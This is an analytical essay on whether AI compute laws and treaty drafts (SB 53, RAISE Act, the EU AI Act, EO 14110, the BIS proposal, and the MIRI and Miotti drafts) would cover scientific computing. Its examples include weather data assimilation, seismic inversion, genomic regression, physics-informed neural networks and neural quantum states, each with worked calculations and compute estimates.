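California's law has a simpler test. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* quotes its definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider describes a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on broad datasets and adaptable to many tasks. A physics simulation is not general-purpose, is not trained, and uses fewer operations than the threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover classified work on El Capitan, which is in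 California.

The original test in New York's RAISE Act required both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, but lawmakers replaced it with California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The cost condition would not have helped separate physics from AI, because an hour on the same chips costs the same for either. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState, the law exempts academic research. This exemption may protect a university that trains a very large scientific model, but it might not cover a government laboratory.

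The EU's definition relies on general ability more than any other. Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act doesn't define "AI model", although the Commission has issued guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

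General ability is hard to measure, so the European Commission relies on its indicator, which is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 as a typical figure for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It revised the number after a public consultation because it decided that smaller models trained by academics and non-profits purely for research were unrepresentative. It chose these types of output because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater degree than any other kind of output.

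The guidelines then give the example of a model trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative figure. The model produces none of the listed kinds of output, which indicates that it is not a general-purpose model. The Commission then checks what the model can do, and confirms this result if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

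The Commission's example is a weather model that learned from data. The Commission gives no example of an ordinary physics simulation, presumably because it saw no need. If a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the general-purpose rules, a program that solves the equations of the atmosphere without any training is even more clearly outside them.

A model without general ability falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, even if its outputs meet the Commission's indicator. Another of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It meets the indicator because it generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently. By the same logic, a weather model that also wrote its forecasts in prose would meet the indicator, and its developer would have to argue that its abilities were too narrow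 for it to count as general-purpose. The Commission accepts that it will need to judge such cases individually.

Article 51 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, but only for a model that is already general-purpose. A narrow model, such as a weather model, could therefore pass that threshold without triggering the presumption.

The definition of a training run in MIRI's draft has no such filter. It requires only that a computer optimise a neural network's parameters, so it covers the weather model in the Commission's example. If that model were trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, it would be exempt from the EU's general-purpose duties but banned under the MIRI draft, unless one of the draft's exceptions applied. If the draft added an exception for narrow models, developers could dispute whether their models qualified.

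### Rules about machines

These words don't help the owner of a supercomputer under a cluster rule. The rule in Executive Order 14110 covered any set of machines in a single data centre that were joined by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". The owner had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

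The wording of the BIS proposal supports reading "for training AI" as a description of how to measure a cluster's speed. The proposal gives the figure as 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips zeros and so inflates the advertised speed, and excluding it makes sense only in a rule about measuring hardware. On this reading, speed is measured in the number formats that training uses, because the same chips are many times slower in FP64. A machine that has never trained a neural network would still count if it could do so fast enough. If the phrase instead limited the rule to clusters that someone intends to use for training, an owner could avoid the rule by stating another purpose.

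Very few machines could reach the threshold, which equals about 101,000 H100 chips in FP16 or half as many in FP8. Neither text names a format. El Capitan, the fastest of the exascale machines at low precision, reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s on the HPL-MxP benchmark, a sixth of the threshold. Its theoretical maximum is higher, but it would have to be six times the benchmark speed for the rule to apply. So the exascale machines probably fell outside the rule because they were too slow, and a successor a few times faster might be covered.

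The BIS proposal dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre, so a research machine split between two linked sites could count as one cluster. It also raised the required network speed to 300 Gbit/s, which would have made it harder for a research machine to qualify. It defined "company" to include academic institutions and research centres. An organisation that acquired a large enough cluster would have had to notify BIS, answer its questions within 30 days, and then confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to pass its thresholds and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies, which suggests that it wasn't thinking of national laboratories.

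The duty to notify applied regardless of what the cluster was used for. In its comment on the proposal, MIRI (2024) suggested that BIS ask owners to report how much of each cluster's use went to training and how much to inference, and to estimate the percentage that went to non-AI tasks. A physics laboratory would then still file a report, but the report would show that its cluster mainly ran simulations. MIRI acknowledged that cloud providers would first have to know what their customers were doing.

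MIRI's treaty draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about 6,300 times lower than the American limit. It applies regardless of what the chips are used for. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a location, if the links between their servers exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if a network lets them work on a job together. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. A university department could own that many for molecular simulation.

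The type of chip does not exempt a cluster from monitoring. MIRI's notes acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and they apply monitoring to any cluster above the limit whose chips "could be configured for training or running AIs". LineShine is covered even though it has only general-purpose processors, because it reaches the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s on HPL-MxP.

Simulation remains legal on such machines, but under supervision. The draft allows only the treaty's parties to own and operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a country that does not sign could lose its weather computer because of what else its chips could be used for. The head of the treaty's agency may change the size limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it.

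Miotti's cluster rule would require governments to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", with advanced hardware defined as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above the Danger Threshold. That is a low bar for a chip, since one H100 working in FP32 could perform 10^21 operations in under six months. Whether a cluster must be reported therefore depends on what counts as "large", and the rule gives no figure. An exascale machine would surely qualify, and the reporting procedure must allow inspectors to check that nobody is using the hardware for AI above the Moratorium Threshold.

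California, New York and the EU instead place their duties for frontier and general-purpose models on the models' developers or providers. In New York, companies that only use or host AI models developed by others are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A supercomputing centre would come under these laws by training its own model, but not merely by owning the machine.

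Rules on training don't cover simulations, but rules on cluster speed do apply to the machines that run them, because speed is a property of the hardware, whichever program is running. Drafters who want cluster rules usually accept that these will cover scientific supercomputers, because they want to find undeclared training and a machine's owner could declare any use. According to MIRI's notes, keeping unmonitored clusters small makes a prohibited run on them infeasibly slow. This only works if the limit applies to every cluster that could train AI, including those that have so far only run physics simulations.

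The table sets out the result for a simulation with no learned component, and for an exascale machine that runs it.

| Text | Operative words on runs | Simulation covered? | Operative words on machines | Exascale machine covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "any model that was trained" with over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | No | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" | Probably not, because too slow |
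| BIS proposal | "any AI model training run" over 10^26, where the model "learns from data" | No | Over 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity" | Probably not, because too slow |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Foundation model trained with over 10^26 operations | No | None | No |
| EU AI Act and Commission guidelines | "General-purpose AI model"; indicator of over 10^23 FLOP plus language, text-to-image or text-to-video output | No | None in the general-purpose rules | No |
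| MIRI draft | "optimizes an AI's parameters" | No | Over 16 H100-equivalents; "every supercomputer" | Yes |
| Miotti draft | Compute "required to develop" AI, including systems whose models people build "manually" | Arguably | "large concentrations of advanced hardware" | Yes |

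## When scientific computing also fits parameters to data

The simplest definition of training is "optimising parameters against data". It covers language models and excludes the simulations described so far, which don't fit parameters to data. But scientists have long fitted huge sets of numbers to observations without neural networks, and the definition would cover that work too. Weather centres do it several times a day, and geophysicists do it to map underground rock. Much of the mathematics is the same as in AI training.

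### Estimating the current weather

A weather forecast is a simulation that starts from the present state of the atmosphere, which nobody knows exactly. The program needs the temperature, humidity and wind in every grid cell, including those over empty ocean. Weather centres use around 10 million observations for each six-hour period, but these are patchy and all contain some error, and satellites measure radiation rather than temperature or wind. Data assimilation estimates the state of a system by combining such observations with a model of how the system changes. The most successful forecasting systems use a method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational assimilation), in which the fourth dimension is time.

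Alan Geer of ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compares this method with machine learning in *Learning earth system models from observations* (2020). A 4D-Var program starts from a "background", which is the last forecast's prediction for the present moment. It then searches for the initial state x with the lowest cost J. With a single number for each quantity, the cost is

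J(x) = (x_b − x)² / σ_b² + Σ_t [y_t − H(M_t(x))]² / σ_t²

Here x_b is the background and σ_b is its typical error. M_t(x) is the result of running the weather simulation from x to time t, and H converts that result into what an instrument would have measured. The actual measurement is y_t, with typical error σ_t. The cost rises if x strays from the background or if the simulation disagrees with the observations, and a given mismatch raises it more when the data have a smaller typical error. Suppose the background gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The cost is lowest at 10.4 °C, which is much closer to the background than to the thermometer reading.

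To lower the cost, the program first runs the simulation forward through a window of 6 or 12 hours and records its mismatch with each observation. It then needs the gradient of J with respect to the initial state. Finding this by trial would take an extra simulation for every number in that state, and a global model can have hundreds of millions of them. Weather centres instead use an adjoint model, a companion program that works backwards through the window. It starts from the mismatches at the end. At each step, it turns the sensitivity of J to the weather at one moment into the sensitivity to the weather a moment earlier, and adds in any mismatches it meets on the way. One backward run gives the whole gradient. In the simplest version of the method, the program then corrects the initial state by

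x_new = x − η · ∂J/∂x

and repeats the cycle. Operational systems use faster variants of this rule, but they rely on the same gradient. The final state starts the new forecast, which in turn supplies the background for the next window.

The same formula, with another letter in place of x, adjusts the weights of a language model. A 4D-Var run is still unlikely to reach a compute threshold, because it has to finish in time for the forecast. An hour on Frontier at its HPCG speed, which is typical of memory-limited programs, is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

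### Mapping the ground from recorded waves

Full-waveform inversion uses the same approach for rock. A survey crew sets off vibrations at many points and records the waves that return to the surface. Waves travel at different speeds through different rocks, so the recordings depend on what lies below. A program starts with a rough three-dimensional map of wave speeds, simulates each vibration through it, and compares the simulated recordings with the real ones. *Seismic wave propagation and inversion with Neural Operators* (2021) gives the loss as the squared difference between the observed and predicted waves, summed over the recordings. An adjoint run carries the mismatches backwards in time to calculate how the loss would change with the wave speed in each cell of the map. The program repeatedly adjusts the map and simulates all the vibrations again until the simulated recordings closely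 match the real ones.

Fitting parameters to data can take far more computation than a single simulation. Suppose one run takes 10^17 FLOP, the figure for the wing on a grid of a billion cells. A survey with 10,000 vibration points and 20 rounds of adjustment, with a forward and a backward run for each point in each round, would then use 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is four times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval for a training run, although each simulation is far below that level.

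### Why the mathematics is the same

An adjoint model and backpropagation, the backward pass of neural-network training, both apply the chain rule from calculus. Take a simulation with two steps, x1 = f(x0) and x2 = g(x1), and a loss J = (x2 − y)². The chain rule gives

dJ/dx0 = 2(x2 − y) · g′(x1) · f′(x0)

Both methods work through this product from left to right, starting with the mismatch. The functions f and g are time steps in a weather model and layers in a neural network. Working in this order keeps the amount of computation manageable, because the program only has to carry one list of sensitivities backwards, however many numbers the initial state contains.

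Specialists in both fields have noticed the equivalence. Geer calls the two ways of calculating the gradient mathematically identical, and *Learning 4DVAR inversion directly from observations* (2022) describes the adjoint mechanism as equivalent to backpropagation. In seismology, Richardson's *Seismic Full-Waveform Inversion Using Deep Learning Tools and Techniques* (2018) implemented the whole method as a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back into itself. Each pass through the network was one time step of the wave simulation, and the parameters it adjusted were the wave speeds in the ground. Richardson used TensorFlow, Google's software for training neural networks, and showed that its gradient was the same as the adjoint gradient. *Theory-guided Pseudo-spectral Full Waveform Inversion via Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the two gradients numerically on a random one-dimensional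 ground model and found small differences, mainly at the edges.

Scientists now use AI developers' software and methods as well as the same mathematics. Richardson's program got closer to the true wave speeds sooner when he used Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, on small batches of the recordings. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) describes a version of 4D-Var in JAX, another Google library common in AI work. JAX derives the gradient automatically, so nobody has to write an adjoint model by hand.

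Scientific computing and AI training still differ in which numbers they adjust. Geer writes both problems as y = h(x, w), where h is the model, x its input or state, w its parameters and y the observations. Data assimilation normally holds w fixed and solves for x, while machine learning holds x fixed and solves for w. Slides by the ocean modeller Patrick Heimbach make the same comparison, with inversion estimating uncertain inputs or physical parameters and training estimating uncertain weights.

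Even this difference has exceptions. Weather centres routinely estimate their instruments' systematic errors along with the weather. Some researchers also let the program adjust constants in the physics, such as those that govern how clouds form, although Geer says earth scientists have not done this widely. These constants are parameters in the ordinary sense, and every later forecast uses them.

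### Exascale statistics

Two papers written for the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding work in high-performance computing, describe fitting models to data on exascale or near-exascale machines. Most of the arithmetic in this work uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent.

Ltaief, Alomairy and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Capturing Genetic Epistasis From Multivariate Genome-Wide Association Studies*, predict disease from DNA. Their data record, for each patient, which variant the patient carries at thousands of places in the genome. The method, kernel ridge regression, has three steps:

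1. The program compares every pair of patients and gives them a similarity, exp(−γ · d²), where d² adds up the squared differences between their variants. Identical patients score 1 and very different ones score near 0.
2. It solves the linear equations (K + αI)W = P, where K is the table of similarities, I the identity matrix, P the known diagnoses and W a table of weights. The constant α stops the weights from fitting every quirk of the data.
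3. For a new patient, it calculates the similarity to each of the original patients and combines these with the weights to give a prediction.

Step 2 produces weights that minimise a loss, but the program computes them directly, by Cholesky factorisation. This splits a symmetric matrix into a triangular matrix and its mirror image, making the equations easy to solve. The factorisation takes about n³/3 operations for an n × n matrix and resembles the calculation in the HPL benchmark.

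The largest run covered 13 million simulated patients, with randomly generated data for 20 million variants, on four-fifths of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, at 1.805 exa-operations per second. The team's formulas for operation counts give about 4.1 × 10^21 operations for this run, or about 38 minutes at that speed. The study on real data used 305,880 people from UK Biobank, a British health database, and 43,333 variants. The team fitted the model to 80% of these people, which took under 10^16 operations by the same formulas. On the remaining 20%, the model's predictions for five diseases had correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for a simpler linear model.

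In the large run, about four-fifths of the operations were comparisons between patients, which the program did mostly in 8-bit integers. A rule that counts only floating-point operations would miss the integer operations. The revoked Executive Order 14110 would have counted them, and tables of genetic variants arguably fall under its lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological sequence data. With three times as many patients and three times as many variants, the run would have needed 1.1 × 10^23 operations.

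The other project is a climate emulator, a statistical model that produces realistic weather data with much less computation than a physics simulation. Abdulah, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Earth System Model Outputs And Saving PetaBytes in their Storage*, describe it as "trained" on 318 billion hourly temperatures. The temperatures come from ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by running 4D-Var on old observations.

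For each place on the globe, the program first fits the average temperature, its daily or seasonal cycles, and its response to greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. It expresses the remaining variation as a sum of wave patterns on a sphere, and fits how the strength of each pattern depends on its own last three values. It treats what is left as noise and computes the covariance of the noise between every pair of patterns. It then factorises the covariance matrix to draw new random noise with the same covariances. Adding everything back together gives a synthetic sequence of temperatures with the right statistics.

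At the finest resolution, about 3.5 km, the covariance matrix has 27.24 million rows. Factorising it takes about 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or just under two hours at the 0.976 exaFLOP/s the team measured on nearly all of Frontier. A matrix 14% wider would need 10^22 FLOP. ERA5 has a resolution of about 25 km, so the finer detail comes from interpolation, and this run too was mainly a test of the computing.

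A regulator who looked only at the machine could easily mistake the emulator for AI training, because the program does dense matrix arithmetic, mostly in FP16. Abdulah and colleagues recommend the approach partly because it replaces the sparse FP64 work of climate simulation with arithmetic that suits chips built for AI. The factorised matrix holds about 370 trillion numbers, far more than the number of weights in any language model.

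Both runs used more operations than Miotti's Danger Threshold of 10^21 but fewer than 10^22, the lowest limit on total operations in the proposals for AI agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares. It covers eight proposals, only four of which give figures.

### Five possible marks of training

These methods suggest five features that a legal definition might use to recognise training:

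- **Optimisation:** the computation adjusts parameters to improve a score.
- **Flexible model:** the parameters belong to a neural network or another general function approximator, meaning a model that can imitate almost any relationship between inputs and outputs if it is large enough.
- **Outside data:** the score depends on observations or examples from outside the program.
- **Reuse:** the result is a model that can answer new inputs.
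- **Generality:** that model can do many different tasks.

The table applies them to the methods in this section, to the search for a better wing shape, and to plain simulation and language-model training for comparison.

| Method | Optimisation | Flexible model | Outside data | Reuse | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow simulation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Search for a better wing shape | Yes | No | No | No | No |
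| 4D-Var | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4D-Var that also adjusts cloud constants | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full-waveform inversion | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Kernel ridge regression | Yes, by direct solution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Climate emulator | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. An engineer can use a finished map of wave speeds to predict the shaking from a new earthquake, but the prediction comes mostly from the wave equation, and the map covers only one region. The climate emulator optimises its fit to the average temperatures, but nearly all the operations in its largest run are for a factorisation that involves no optimisation. I count kernel ridge regression as flexible because, with a Gaussian similarity measure and enough examples, it can approximate any continuous function.

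Optimisation is a poor test on its own because it rules out only plain simulation. If it were the legal definition of AI training, the hypothetical seismic survey would need approval from an AI regulator. Some papers already use the language of training for such work. *Deep Neural Helmholtz Operators for 3D Elastic Wave Propagation and Inversion* (2023) describes a full-waveform inversion in which a neural network with frozen weights replaces the wave simulation. It calls the velocities in the ground "the objects of training", although no AI model changes.

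Adding a requirement for outside data barely helps. It would exclude the wing search but still cover weather forecasting and seismology. It would also miss some real AI training, because a program can learn a game by playing against itself. MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly includes such self-play.

Requiring a flexible model does much more to separate AI training from scientific computing. Weather and seismic programs adjust numbers inside equations that physicists wrote, and those equations can describe only air or rock, however long the programs run. The simplest wording would name neural networks, as MIRI's definition does. That test is fairly precise and excludes 4D-Var, full-waveform inversion and both statistical models.

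MIRI's definition isn't perfectly precise. Richardson's wave speeds are parameters in MIRI's sense if his program counts as a neural network, as he says it does. Geer also shows that 4D-Var is equivalent to a recurrent network. A sensible regulator would not treat an oil survey as AI, but the wording "general function approximator" justifies this better than "neural network" does, because Richardson's network can represent only waves.

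Naming neural networks also ties the law to today's technology, a problem MIRI's drafters recognise. They expect that a new approach to AI would force the parties to update the agreement, and that enforcement could become much harder if the new approach needed fewer AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved techniques. This would catch a new way to train neural networks, but not a new kind of model that doesn't use them, because the list applies only to training runs, which the agreement defines in terms of neural networks.

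The broader wording would take longer to become outdated, but it covers kernel ridge regression, and with it a lot of ordinary statistics. At today's scale, that would burden scientists little. But if genetic studies grew past 10^22 operations, the MIRI draft would require their owners to hand over the code and give inspectors supervised access to the medical records used as data.

Reuse is closer to the reason for capping training. A finished AI model is dangerous because people can copy it and put it to new uses, whereas an estimate of this morning's weather is of little use by next week. Requiring reuse excludes plain 4D-Var and the wing search, and a laboratory can usually say before a run starts whether it will produce a model or a one-off answer. But weather models with adjusted cloud constants and the statistical models also pass this test, so it can't replace the requirement for a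 flexible model. The two requirements work best together, and only kernel ridge regression, of the scientific methods in the table, meets both.

A generality test would exclude that as well, and it matches the worry about superintelligence better than any other criterion. But generality is the hardest criterion to establish in time, because a cap has to apply before there is a model to test. The European Commission's output indicator only partly solves this problem. A generality test would also miss narrow models that some governments consider dangerous, such as the biological models that the American order singled out. So generality works better as a reason to exempt a model that has already met the other tests than as part of the definition of training.

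Even a test that combines flexibility and reuse will become harder to apply as scientists put neural networks inside their physical models. Geer suggests letting a weather centre's assimilation system learn new representations of clouds from observations, with neural networks as one option. *Auto-differentiable data assimilation* (2026) presents a framework that learns a model of the system's behaviour and the assimilation method's settings directly from noisy observations. Such a program estimates the weather and trains a reusable model in the same run.

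## Neural networks that solve or replace physics equations

Scientists increasingly use neural networks for work that simulations used to do. A network can solve the equations itself, imitate a finished simulation, or replace one part of a larger program. In each case, a computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which MIRI's draft treaty treats as a training run. Some ordinary physics calculations therefore count as training under the treaty once a scientist switches to a neural network, even if the scientific question stays the same.

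### Solving an equation by training

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time as input and gives the physical quantities there, such as velocity and pressure, as output. Its weights start as random numbers, and the training program adjusts them to reduce the loss

L(w) = (1/N) Σ_i R(x_i, t_i)² + λ_b · B(w) + λ_d · D(w)

R is the residual, the amount left over when the program puts the network's output into the physical equation with every term on one side. It would be zero everywhere if the network solved the equation exactly, and the program checks it at N chosen points. B is the average squared mismatch between the network's output and what is known at the edges and at the start, such as that air stands still at the surface of a wing. D is the squared mismatch with measurements, if there are any. The constants λ_b and λ_d set how much B and D count.

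Tahimi (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, works through a small case, the equation y′ + y = 0 with y(0) = 1. Its exact solution is y = e^(−t). The network has 22 parameters and turns a time t into a guess ŷ(t). There are no measurements, so the loss has two terms:

L = (1/N) Σ_i [ŷ′(t_i) + ŷ(t_i)]² + 10 · [ŷ(0) − 1]²

Tahimi first picks the weights by hand and checks the equation at one point, t = 0.5. The network's output there is 0.1768, and its slope is 0.5513. The equation requires these to sum to zero, but they sum to 0.7281, so the squared residual is 0.5301. At t = 0, the output is −0.1210 instead of 1, a squared error of 1.2566. The loss weights this second error by 10, giving 0.5301 + 10 × 1.2566, or about 13.1. The program then computes the gradient of the loss by backpropagation and updates each parameter by the same rule as in language-model training.

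For the full run, Tahimi used random starting weights, 30 points between t = 0 and t = 1, and 15,000 rounds of adjustment. The loss fell from about 12 to 0.000006. At t = 1, the network's output was 0.36766, compared with an exact value of 0.36788. The program never used values of the true solution.

Training this network is the same as solving the equation, and the finished weights encode the solution. Running the network with a time as input gives y at that time. Time is its only input, so solving the equation from a different starting value, such as y(0) = 2, would need a new training run, just as a new wing needs a new flow simulation.

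The method is wasteful on a problem this easy. By a rough count, the training took 10^8 operations. The classical Runge–Kutta method, which carries y forward to t = 1 in ten small steps, needs fewer than 200 operations, and its error there is several hundred times smaller. Tahimi makes the same point and presents the example only as teaching material.

Wang, Sankaran and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Three-dimensional Turbulence with Physics-informed Neural Networks*, used PINNs on a much harder problem, the Navier–Stokes equations for turbulent flow. Training one network for the whole period gave worse results, so they divided time into short windows and trained a separate network for each. The final state of one window became the starting condition of the next, much as in ordinary time-stepping.

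The slowest of their three tests followed a vortex as it broke up into turbulence. It needed about 80 windows, each of which took 7.45 hours on one NVIDIA H200, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. At the chip's full FP32 speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s, each window used at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP and the whole test at most 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a seventieth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Even at the chip's much higher FP16 speed, the total would be only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

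A regulator would still have to decide whether to count this as one run or 80. Each network is a separate model, but Wang and colleagues started each one from the finished weights of the one before, so the 80 runs could also count as one long run.

Most PINNs are much smaller. *Sparse-Supervised Hybrid Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Incompressible Flows Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) reports about two hours on an NVIDIA T4, an older and slower chip, plus an hour on an ordinary processor. In two hours, a T4 can perform at most about 6 × 10^16 FLOP in FP32, about 170,000 times less than 10^22.

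### Where PINNs win and lose

On routine problems, ordinary solvers usually beat PINNs. In *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?*, Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023) compared PINNs with the finite element method, which divides space into small pieces and solves for simple functions on each. They tested three kinds of equation in one to three dimensions. PINNs didn't beat the finite element method on solution time and accuracy, though some were faster at evaluating solutions once trained. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) describe PINNs as orders of magnitude slower than standard methods on forward problems, where the equations and starting conditions are known and the solution is not.

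Newer results show a smaller gap in running time between PINNs and conventional solvers. *PINN-LPCDD* (2026) trains PINNs on flows in which different fluids meet. In one dimension, training took 7 to 15 minutes, compared with 1.4 minutes for a conventional solver. In two dimensions, training took nearly two hours on a graphics processor, about five minutes longer than a conventional solver on 16 processor cores. But a graphics processor can do far more arithmetic than 16 cores in the same time, so the PINN may have used many more operations.

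*Physics Informed Neural Network-based Computational Method for Accelerating Time-Periodic Unsteady CFD Simulations* (2026) compares a physics-informed neural network (PINN) with a conventional solver on a flow in a box that settles into a repeating cycle. The PINN ran 5 to 10 times faster than the solver. It was also more accurate than the solver on the solver's two coarser grids, but not on the finest. The solver stepped forward through time, while the PINN solved for the repeating state directly. A conventional method built to find repeating states might narrow the gap, so the result shows an advantage over one solver, not over conventional methods in general.

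PINNs are more useful where ordinary solvers work poorly. *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), a review of their use in engineering, finds that they have an advantage in combining equations with measurements, in problems with many dimensions, and in shapes that are hard to divide into a grid. In an inverse problem, for example, a physical constant is unknown, and the program fits it together with the network's weights, using the measurement term in the loss. This is the same task as mapping wave speeds in rock, except that a neural network represents the wave.

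Few people currently have reason to use an exascale machine to train a PINN for an ordinary flow. But proposed rules treat even small PINNs oddly. If two engineers solve the same equation for the same wing, one with finite elements and one with a PINN, only the second adjusts a neural network's parameters. Above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft would therefore require approval only for the PINN calculation. A PINN that uses no measurements has no data to learn from, so it arguably fell outside the BIS proposal's definition of training.

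### Finding a molecule's lowest energy

The electrons in a molecule obey the Schrödinger equation. Its solutions are wavefunctions, written ψ, which assign a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. The square of that number gives the probability of the arrangement. Chemists mostly want the ground state, the wavefunction with the lowest energy, because it determines how strongly atoms bind. No trial wavefunction can have an average energy below the ground state's, so lowering a trial wavefunction's energy always brings it closer to the ground state's energy.

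Hydrogen, with its single electron, is simple enough to do by hand. Take the guess ψ = e^(−ar), where r is the distance from the nucleus and a is an adjustable number. Its average energy, in units called hartrees, is

E(a) = a²/2 − a

At a = 0.8, the energy is −0.48 and the slope is a − 1 = −0.2. A gradient step with η = 0.5 moves a to 0.9 and the energy to −0.495. Further steps approach a = 1 and E = −0.5, which is the exact answer.

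A neural quantum state replaces the single number a with the weights of a neural network. *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers four designs: FermiNet, PauliNet, Psiformer and Orbformer. The last two use attention, which is also central to language models. All four combine the network's outputs in determinants, so the sign of ψ flips when two electrons swap places, as physics requires.

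For more than a few electrons, nobody can average the energy over every arrangement, so the program takes a sample. It moves the electrons around at random and accepts or rejects each move in such a way that arrangements turn up in proportion to ψ². For each sampled arrangement, it calculates a local energy, E_loc = (Hψ)/ψ, where H is the operator that gives the electrons' kinetic and electrical energy. The loss is the average, and its gradient has a simple form:

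L(w) = average of E_loc over arrangements drawn from ψ²

∂L/∂w = 2 · average of (E_loc − L) · ∂ log|ψ| / ∂w

Moving the weights against this gradient makes ψ smaller where the local energy is above average and larger where it is below. The program then draws new arrangements from the changed ψ and repeats the cycle.

A neural quantum state is trained on examples that the network itself generates, much like a program that learns a game through self-play. A law that counted self-generated examples as data in order to cover self-play would also cover neural quantum states.

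Xiao and colleagues timed the calculations on an NVIDIA A5000 in FP32, with 1,024 sampled arrangements at once. The calculations took fractions of a second for small molecules and seconds for ethane and for C4H4, which has 28 electrons. A run of 200,000 steps at five seconds each would last about 12 days and use at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/300 of 10^22. The real total would be lower, because Xiao and colleagues found that the chip often waits for data.

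These runs will probably grow. *Accurate Ab-initio Neural-network Solutions to Large-Scale Electronic Structure Problems* (2025) reports that the computation per step rises with the cube of the number of electrons, while Xiao and colleagues cite the fourth power for the method. The computation for CCSD(T), an established method, rises with the seventh power, so doubling the number of electrons multiplies it by 128, compared with 8 or 16 for a neural quantum state. Chemists therefore have a reason to use networks for large molecules. On the same assumptions, the ceiling for a run would reach 10^22 FLOP at between 120 and 200 electrons, compared with the 102 in caffeine.

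Limited accuracy may hold this growth back. *Toward Predictive Hydride Bond Energetics with Neural-Network Wavefunctions* (2026) tested the approach on single metal atoms and came close to the reference energies for most of them. For nickel, the energy was still about 0.012 hartrees (about 7.5 kilocalories per mole) too high at the end of training, while chemists usually aim for errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

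An ordinary neural quantum state describes a single molecule, so its weights are as specialised as a PINN's. In *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions*, Foster and Schätzle (2025) trained Orbformer on 22,000 molecular structures and then fine-tuned it on new molecules, with an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole on the reactions they tested. The training structures come without known solutions, since the energy still serves as the loss, but the weights can be reused on other molecules and so are worth keeping and copying. California's law also uses the term "foundation model", but it requires the model to be general-purpose, and Orbformer can do only quantum chemistry.

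### Networks that imitate simulations

A surrogate model learns from the results of simulations instead of from the equations. Suppose an engineer simulates the flow around 1,000 wings and saves the results. The program then trains a network G to predict the flow u_i from the shape a_i by reducing

L(w) = (1/N) Σ_i ‖G(a_i) − u_i‖²

which is the average squared difference between the predicted and simulated flows. After that, a single forward pass gives a prediction for a new wing. A neural operator is a surrogate that turns one whole field into another, such as the wind now into the wind an hour later, and can in principle work on a different grid from the one in its training data.

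Neural networks can also learn from the equations instead of simulation data. In *LESnets (Large-Eddy Simulation nets)*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) put the flow equations into the loss, as in a PINN, which let them train a neural operator without any time series of flow data. The operator could predict flows outside its training conditions. *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026) gives a PINN the properties of the design, such as a layer's stiffness, as extra inputs, so that one training run covers a whole range of designs.

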